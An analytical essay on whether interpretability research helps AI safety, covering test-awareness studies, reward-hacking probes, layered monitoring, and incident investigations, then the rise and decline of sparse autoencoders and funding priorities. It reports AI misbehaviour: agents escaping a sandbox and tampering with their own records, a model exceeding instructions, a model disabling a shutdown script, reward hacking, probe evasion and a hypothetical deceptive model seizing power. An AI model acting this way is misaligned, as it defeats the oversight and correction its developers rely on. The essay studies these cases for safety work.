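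In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like a lie about the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out before calling the tool. A second method, which traces how features affect an answer, supported this explanation. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. A more suspicious reader could interpret the same evidence differently. The distinction matters because a model that relies on its own arithmetic needs a different remedy from one that plans to deceive.

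### Does the model know it is being tested?

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises how Anthropic dealt with this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never took the harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to elicit one, but in more than 80% of them its output stated that the scenario might be a test.

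Researchers then looked for patterns of activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing the model's activity on "The following is a fictional scenario" with its activity on "The following is a real scenario". They suppressed these patterns while the model ran, a technique called steering. The model then mentioned tests less often, and it took the harmful action up to 8 or 9% of the time with some patterns, though between 0 and 5% in most settings. Suppressing random patterns had neither effect.

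The model had already written down its suspicion that it was being tested, so a black-box method was enough to reveal it. Steering added evidence that the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. The smaller increases in misbehaviour are weak evidence, because a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of behaving well in 100 scenarios. A rate of 8 or 9% is harder to attribute to luck. Even at that rate, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11% of the time. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. If so, steering removed that reminder along with the suspicion, and real situations might remind the model in some other way.

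A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Opus 4.6 by having an NLA describe the activations at 50 random points in each transcript. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations with users.

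Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. The figures rose when they steered the model towards suspicion and fell when they steered it away, and they tended to fall when the prompts were rewritten to be more realistic. These checks support comparisons between tests, but a figure of 26% doesn't mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, probably because the 50 points were scattered over several thousand and missed the relevant passage.

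An easier method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. The researchers accept that this might work, but they prefer NLAs because a deceptive model could lie and the question might lead the model to notice clues it had missed the first time. Those are good reasons to expect NLAs to do better, but a direct comparison would be more convincing.

### Probes and monitors at work

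Developers can't run a full audit on every task a model performs, so they also need monitors that take little compute. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers used simple, made-up code examples to find a pattern of activations that accompanies cheating. To check what the pattern meant, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat.

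Goodfire reports that its probes caught cheating that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning. The probes also worked on data quite unlike their training examples. The company found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its examples of reward hacking include reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation, but a model can do both without cheating. This broad definition raises the measured rate. It also makes the comparison with other monitors harder to interpret, because an attempt that only the probe flags could be a false alarm.

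OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are a language model that reviews activity, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and, finally, people.

A probe can make monitoring cheaper or more thorough, but usually not both. Suppose a company's models take 100 dangerous actions among millions of harmless ones. A language model that reviews everything would catch 80 of them, and a probe would catch 50. If the language model reviews only what the probe flags, the two catch about 40, at a small fraction of the cost. If it still reviews everything and the probe raises separate alarms, they catch about 90, but the company saves nothing. These figures assume the two make unrelated mistakes. A probe that catches only what the language model would have caught anyway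 is useless as a second alarm. Nanda, whom Henry quotes, similarly argues that interpretability can add value as one of several safeguards even if it misses many things, as long as it doesn't miss the same things as the others.

Anthropic also runs monitors in production that are based on models' internal activity, using tools that translate the activity into text. Lindsey (2026), writing for the company's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says these aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

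Monitors may do even worse against a model that has learned to evade them. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. The attackers needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, and ordinary users have neither. But developers control training and could cause the same failure by accident. If they reward a model whenever a monitor classifies its internal activity as harmless, the model may learn to pass that monitor without otherwise changing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this worry about NLAs.

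### Why less readable reasoning raises the value of internal methods

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. In July 2026, AI agents working on a security test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This black-box method would apparently have been enough to alert the team without access to the agents' internals.

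However, written reasoning may become less useful. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

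Internal methods would become more valuable, even without improving, if models wrote down less of their reasoning. In the example above, the reviewer catches 80 of the 100 dangerous actions, and the probe catches half of the remaining 20, so it adds 10. If the reviewer caught only 40 because it had less reasoning to read, the same probe would add 30, since more of the actions it catches would be ones the reviewer missed.

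The argument depends on the probe working as well on new models as on old ones, which someone has to check for each new model. Developers could also respond without interpretability, by trying to keep written reasoning informative. For instance, they could avoid punishing a model for what it writes there, since punishment may teach it to leave things out.

### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which the company's own models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts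 for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

These searches found the incidents by examining transcripts, which is a black-box method. Interpretability is more useful for explaining the incidents. Before deciding what to fix, investigators need to know whether a model believed it was in a simulation or realised that it was attacking a real company, and its actions might look the same either way. The question also arises in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), about a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Lindsey gives both investigations as examples of work in which the interpretability team has invested heavily, because such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking"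 when it acted.

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no such help from interpretability. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched how to edit or delete these records. METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Evidence from the model's internals would have been valuable because the agents couldn't edit it as easily. But Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of interpretability in either. METR couldn't even question the main model involved, which OpenAI said wasn't available to its own researchers either.

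So the investigation that most needed evidence beyond the agents' own words had none. Better interpretability tools alone wouldn't have changed that, because a company also has to keep the model available or record some of its activity at the time.

### Would other methods do each job better?

Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Much of the later evidence fits his claim. Searches of transcripts found Anthropic's incidents, and in the audit, a text search was enough when agents had the right documents. But he was too pessimistic about some tasks. NLAs helped auditors who had no training data and detected signs of test awareness in transcripts where the model had written nothing about it.

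He also complained that interpretability explains behaviour only after somebody has noticed it in another way. Researchers had measured language models' performance and already knew that the models suddenly learn to copy patterns during training. Induction heads explained the change afterwards. In the two Opus 4.6 cases, people also saw the odd answers before they looked inside the model. A later explanation can still be useful if it leads to a repair, as it did with the mistranslated training data.

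Segerie was most critical of "enumerative safety", the idea that researchers could list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may need it to recognise a threat. Similarly, the Mythos features described earlier had alarming labels but a restraining effect. Harmful behaviour can also come from a combination of features that are harmless on their own. This is a strong objection to certifying a model by inspecting its parts one at a time, but a weaker objection to using a probe, whose users only need to know how often its alarms are right.

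Another criticism is that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have learned nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the scientists had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks with random weights, including plausible explanations produced by probes, SAEs and searches for circuits.

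A successful probe doesn't prove that a model has learned a concept or uses it. In one demonstration, a probe could partly distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a randomised language model. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, so the probe can learn that the activations produced by "awful" tend to come from bad reviews, although the network itself hasn't learned what a bad review is.

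*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and checking how much better it does on the trained one. For probes, this test removed some false findings and made others look much smaller. The test can't fix a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. Suppose either of two components can produce a behaviour alone. Disabling one changes nothing because the other takes over, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Disabling both at once would reveal the mistake, but a large network has too many combinations to try them all.

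These problems matter less for monitoring than for explanation. A company can measure how often a monitor catches known cases of cheating, even if no one has correctly explained why it works. But when investigators use internal activity to explain why a model broke into a company's systems, they have no known answer to check against, and a plausible but false explanation could lead them to fix the wrong thing. So it is important to corroborate the explanation with other methods, as in the case of the rigged tool.

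Potts defends interpretability against several broader doubts. Some people think neural networks are too complicated to understand, and he replies that humans built them and that biologists study living things with fewer advantages. Others would rather just improve models than analyse them, and he replies that even they should hope someone else is developing theories. That is a good case for having some interpretability researchers, but not for any particular number.

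He also disputes the claim that interpretability has led to no improvements. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of looking inside image classifiers to build a better one, and the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of later language models. But these advances made models more capable, not safer, and in August 2025 Potts admitted that he still had no success story for safety. The mistranslated training data comes close, since internal evidence helped researchers trace a fault to its source. However, the fault was minor, a model answering in the wrong language, and nobody was hiding it.

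### What still depends on future progress

Interpretability already gives auditors useful hypotheses and adds alarms to monitoring systems. Both uses can tolerate frequent mistakes because something else can expose them, such as a document in the training data or a second reviewer. The field's larger goals require tools that people could trust without such a check.

Amodei, for example, hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also hopes that researchers could characterise all the dangerous knowledge a model has. At present, developers learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it. A probe that detects most known jailbreaks falls short of blocking them all, because it may miss methods that were not in its training examples.

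Showing that a model is not deceptive would be harder still. Segerie cites the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, where only the two highest levels offer some means of dealing with deception. Segerie put the field at level two in 2023. Hubinger also pointed out that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception during an audit. It may behave well because doing so is usually to its advantage when someone is watching, and form a plan to seize power only when it first gets the chance. Auditors who could read its current thoughts perfectly would then find no such plan. They would have to work out from its internals what it would do in situations it had never encountered, which no existing method can do.

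## Did the field change course when results disappointed?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer the clearest test of whether interpretability researchers respond to evidence or follow one another. Starting in late 2023, work on SAEs became one of the field's main activities within about a year. In early 2025, simpler methods beat SAEs in public tests.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the list of activations at one point in a model, x, and turns it into a longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. An encoder does the first step and a decoder does the second:

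f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the pattern of activations that one feature adds when it is active. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this sum as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is large when the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with every feature the SAE uses, and λ sets how large that increase is.

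Suppose λ is 0.5 and an activation contains "bridge" at strength 1 and "fog" at strength 0.2, where the two patterns have length 1 and are at right angles. If the SAE records "bridge" at strength a, it adds (1 − a)² + 0.5a to the sum, which is lowest when a is 0.75. For "fog", (0.2 − a)² + 0.5a is lowest when a is zero, so the SAE leaves it out. The penalty keeps the list short enough for people to read, but it also makes the SAE discard information the model may be using. Later designs replaced this penalty with other rules, but any SAE that keeps only a few features has to leave something out.

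People, or another language model, then label each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

### Why it looked like the solution

Early researchers tried to understand networks one neuron at a time and often failed. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If that is right, researchers can't read the neurons directly and need a tool that separates the concepts first.

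SAEs seemed to be that tool. In October 2023 Anthropic tried one on a small, single-layer language model. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it. The SAE's features scored far higher. By May 2024 the company had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Strengthening one of them made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also trained large SAEs that year.

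Nobody seems to have counted every paper that followed, but the *Shallow review* lists 44 papers on sparse methods from only about a year of research.

Researchers had good reason to try SAEs, but the early evidence mostly concerned whether their features had sensible labels. That is a weak test, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports plausible SAE explanations even for networks with random weights. Hardly anyone had checked whether SAEs performed useful tasks better than other methods.

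### The first warnings

One way to test an SAE is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually made a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits of SAE features requires SAEs at several layers, which could degrade the model further.

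He thought many people outside interpretability didn't realise this, partly because of how papers reported the results. A common measure compared using the SAE with deleting the activations. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations deleted and 2.4 with the SAE. The SAE has "recovered" 95% of the loss, which sounds excellent, but an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 could undo most of the benefit of a very expensive training run.

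Two prominent researchers replied. Leo Gao, who had worked on SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed and called the common measure misleading. Nanda also agreed, but he guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors, and said nobody knew how to evaluate their quality. Anthropic also openly discussed the remaining problems in its *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), which included a piece by Olah called "The Next Five Hurdles". Leading researchers knew SAEs were inaccurate, but they disagreed about how much this mattered.

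### Simple methods do better

In January 2025 a Stanford group that included Potts released AxBench, which compared SAEs with other methods on two tasks, using two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. The first task was to detect whether a text contained a given concept. The score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The second task was steering, which here meant making the model work the concept into a fluent, relevant answer, and it was scored from 0 to 2.

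| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in plain words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest internal methods. Researchers average the activations for texts that contain the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. Difference in means beat SAEs at both tasks, but prompting easily beat it at steering.

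Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from unreliable feature labels, since using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the score from 0.70 to 0.92. But anyone who has labelled examples can use difference in means instead of an SAE. The comparison doesn't cover finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, the task where SAEs have the clearest advantage.

Google DeepMind's team published its own negative results in March 2025. The researchers had expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to cope better with unfamiliar data. They tested this by trying to detect harmful requests, including kinds of jailbreak missing from the training examples. An ordinary probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the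 unfamiliar cases. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

SAEs also did badly at making models forget dangerous knowledge, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But in at least one study, by another group, they seemed to make better detectors of personal information, except when all the data was in English. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were good at turning up unexpected things inside a model, but that researchers who knew what they were looking for should build a dataset and use that. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but it gave them a lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

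### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic work

On 1 December 2025 the same team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda and seven colleagues gave several reasons:

- Reverse engineering was still far from its goal. Networks seemed to have some clear structure that explained the main influences on their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affected performance. Research had made little progress on the messy part.
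- Interpretability's practical successes had come from partial understanding, so complete understanding might not be necessary.
- Current models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, such as recognising tests. There were now real problems to work on, and perhaps not much time before much more powerful AI.
- The team had fooled itself about SAEs. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of features, without knowing what level of accuracy would make the SAE useful.

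Its remedy was the objective stand-in task mentioned earlier, which it calls a "proxy task". Researchers should believe in advance that success on the task would be real progress. They should first try the methods that take the least effort, and explore freely for only a fixed period, often two weeks, before checking whether they have found anything.

This can lead far from reverse engineering, as one of the team's own investigations shows. While solving a series of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. They ended the investigation without looking at the model's internals. The result may not generalise, because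 another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer instruction.

The team said its new programme was broader than mechanistic interpretability, and it didn't care much whether it kept the name. Headcounts may therefore understate the field's response, since a team can change most of its work and still count as an interpretability team.

### Anthropic's shift

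Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact, but that over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Anthropic's reasons differ from Google DeepMind's in emphasis. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey gives more weight to the company's new need to catch misbehaviour that models no longer put into words and to explain past incidents. A team can respond to such needs without concluding that its old work failed. Anthropic also kept some longer-term research, including basic science on how models think and how training generalises.

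It did not abandon SAEs either. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and presents a new version that averages activity over a whole turn of conversation.

### Were SAEs necessary in the first place?

In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, challenged the reason for using SAEs at all. He and Olah had found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

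He also retrained the image model, keeping its size and training data the same but making ordinary improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that start with one idea and expand to related ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

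A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction separately as a "neuron pole." He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The audits were preliminary, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function and how many weak activations to include.

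In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally on another Qwen model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many small subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons, however, did mix unrelated concepts.

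Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by asking what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. For example, one neuron adds "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, a pairing that looks random if one considers only what activates the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

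These findings don't settle whether neurons are more useful than SAEs. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on practical tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and SAEs had the same weakness. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods, helped auditors find hidden behaviour, and need no extra training.

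### Doubts about the neuron findings

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire's figures on switching off activations came from a single model, and tested 23 open ones. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear label, nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one word.

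Goodfire's figure also left out a subnetwork that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the same model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how each model sorts text before it reaches the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire used.

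*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for testing neuron-level descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers most need help with unusual situations, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail.

The neuron findings could start a bandwagon of their own. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the subject. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire. Attention from someone that prominent can attract researchers before anyone has replicated the main result.

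### How long did the correction take?

Bushnaq's warning is a reasonable starting point, though there may have been earlier ones. It dates from July 2024 at the earliest.

| Date | Event | Months since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AxBench finds that simple methods beat SAEs | 6 |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes negative results and gives SAEs lower priority | 8 |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind announces its pragmatic turn | 17 |
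| December 2026 | Anthropic describes its own shift | 29 |

Eight months is quick for research, since many projects take that long to go from idea to paper. Anthropic's delay was shorter than 29 months, because its priorities had been changing for a year before Lindsey described them.

In a simple information cascade, even modest public bad news makes many newcomers reconsider. Bushnaq's post doesn't seem to have had that effect, since dozens of papers on sparse methods came out around 2025. But many of the researchers may never have seen the post, and some of the projects had probably begun before it appeared. The paper counts could also fit a different explanation, that people were following prestige and would have kept working on SAEs until the leading teams changed direction.

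Researchers who learn well from disappointing results would drop SAEs for tasks where other methods did better and keep them for tasks where they helped. The two leading teams did roughly that. Google DeepMind's team also tested whether much of its own recent work was a poor investment, and published the results when they showed that it was.

The Google DeepMind team's main mistake was measuring the wrong thing. In the bandit models, researchers learn how good an approach is by trying it. The team tried SAEs, but by its own account it learned little either way in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper about whether they could deliver what it hoped. This was because the team could not judge whether an SAE was useful from better reconstruction. More independent researchers would not have helped much if they had all used the same measure.

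A harsher comment on the announcement came from a researcher who had deliberately left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems. He blamed a culture of "genius worship", particularly around Olah, and thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable. This wasn't just hindsight, because his scepticism was on record years earlier. But he had doubted mechanistic interpretability as a whole, and some of its tools have since proved useful.

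Nobody appears to have checked whether students with no previous work on SAEs kept choosing them at the same rate after March 2025. If they did so without a reason such as discovering unknown concepts, they were probably copying others or using whatever tools were available.

### Has ambitious work become the neglected option?

Two leading teams have now moved in the same direction, but not independently. The day after Google DeepMind's announcement, Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on test awareness, one of the case studies that had influenced him. The announcement acknowledges Lindsey's feedback and has a section on how his team works. Anthropic's later shift is therefore not an independent judgement that ambitious interpretability was failing. Both teams were also reacting to the same changes in AI models, which could justify similar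 decisions even if neither had copied the other.

Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers have kept finding simpler circuits that describe a model's computation more faithfully, including in OpenAI's work on models with few connections. He also thinks that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what has gone wrong. For example, a programmer with several theories about a fault can see which is right by following each step of the program instead of only watching its output. Critics replied that describing the value of complete understanding is easy but doesn't make it possible.

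One commenter on the pragmatic announcement objected that major breakthroughs rarely come from planning for impact. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible, especially before they had developed them. He also worried that younger safety researchers no longer even tried to solve the whole problem. Someone else replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can greatly reduce the risk without "solving" alignment.

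Judging all interpretability research by whether it beats simpler methods on a current task is also risky. Research that teaches people something true about models but doesn't improve a score may lose support, and the field would then have less knowledge to draw on when the simpler methods stop working.

Nanda and his colleagues accept part of this. They say that work driven purely by curiosity may produce the biggest insights, that some of the field should do it, and that their own team disagrees about how much. They admit that in a strict sense they are giving up on complete reverse engineering. But they expect curiosity-driven work to attract too many people because researchers enjoy it most, so they want the next researcher to be more pragmatic. They call it a fair objection that ambitious reverse engineering may not be overcrowded, and say they find it hard to tell.

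Headcounts suggest that ambitious work was not neglected when they wrote. The midpoints of the *Shallow review*'s estimates for 2025 are 150 people working on reverse engineering and 45 on pragmatic interpretability, so if 50 people switched to pragmatic work, the two would be about equal. No comparable estimate exists for the end of 2026, after Anthropic's shift. Headcounts also don't measure what the people who switched could do, and researchers at leading companies can study the most advanced models and have far more computing power than most academics.

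Ambitious work still has support elsewhere. OpenAI had an interpretability team pursuing it when Gao wrote, and Goodfire's neuron research also aims to understand networks on their own terms. One commenter on Gao's post thought it was good for OpenAI and Google DeepMind to take complementary approaches, as long as both published their results.

The neuron findings could also mean that adding a researcher to ambitious work achieves more than it did in 2024, because researchers who can read a network's neurons directly don't need to train an SAE first. The next study inneratom-ai plans is an independent test of Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. If that estimate holds for other companies' models and for the unusual texts that testingthewaters lists, the case for moving some researchers back to ambitious work will be stronger. It would be stronger still if neurons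 could also beat a simple classifier at something developers need.

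## Would a more even spread of effort make success more likely?

Most claims about where the next alignment researcher should go rest on one person's judgement. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, combined the judgements of 53 people. Between December 2024 and March 2025 these experts rated areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, from a list of 105. For each area they chose to rate, they said how far they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, with two statements:

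- Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- An extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25. Seventy-six areas had enough ratings for a ranking.

### What experts would fund next

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
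|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 55 | Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 |
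| 59 | Embedded agency (a branch of agent foundations) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |

The experts preferred validating and applying interpretability methods to analyzing features and circuits. Validating and applying methods was also among the five areas with the least disagreement, while feature and circuit analysis had the second most. Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view nine months after the survey closed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from many institutions, likewise describes the frontier of mechanistic interpretability as finding techniques that beat black-box methods.

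On the survey's ratings, some neglected agendas deserve more money and others are neglected for good reason, so they don't support an even spread of effort. Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30, but embedded agency and decision theory, which also have few researchers, ranked 59th and 53rd.

The exact ranks mean little, because only six to eight people rated each of the three interpretability areas in the table. Feature and circuit analysis would have risen from 60th to 49th if one of the seven people who rated its importance had answered 5 instead of 1. Only about a tenth of the 515 people invited took part, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own subjects.

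The $10 million would also expand some agendas far more than others. At $200,000 per person per year, it would pay 25 researchers for two years. That would roughly double the number of people in multi-agent safety but add only 3 to 7% to interpretability. The two-year limit further disadvantages slow work. Three experts gave research on the mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning the maximum score for importance, but its average tractability score was only 3.5. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger programmes lasting several years.

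An older survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), found more enthusiasm for interpretability. Its respondents were about 125 alignment researchers, mostly recruited through LessWrong. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theory, but they thought existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches poorly. Berg and his colleagues suspect that people like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. They work for a company that pursues neglected approaches, so they have an interest in that explanation.

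Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 ranking since the disappointing results on sparse autoencoders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was meant to collect points of broad agreement, not to produce a ranking. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, describes funders as still investing in a "fog".

### How much does a second agenda add?

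The survey scored each area separately, but an agenda's value also depends on what else the field is doing. Suppose two agendas each have a 30% chance of solving the problem, and one success is enough. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 49% chance that both fail (0.7 × 0.7), and so a 51% chance that at least one succeeds.

Now suppose both agendas depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 60% chance of success, and if it is false, both fail. Each agenda still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only

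0.5 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.42

If putting everyone on one agenda would raise its chance of success from 30% to 40%, splitting the field is clearly better when the agendas are independent (51% against 40%), but only slightly better when they share the assumption (42% against 40%).

More generally, if the shared assumption has probability q and each agenda's overall chance stays at 30%, at least one succeeds with probability

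0.6 − 0.09/q

This falls to 0.40 when q is 0.45. If the assumption is any less likely than that, the field should concentrate on one agenda.

A weaker agenda can therefore be the better addition. If the second agenda had only a 20% chance of success but didn't depend on the assumption, the chance of at least one success would be 44%, slightly higher than with the stronger agenda that depends on it. A funder who ranks agendas one by one, as in the survey, would miss this.

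### Which agendas would fail together?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together, which is no better than having one safeguard.

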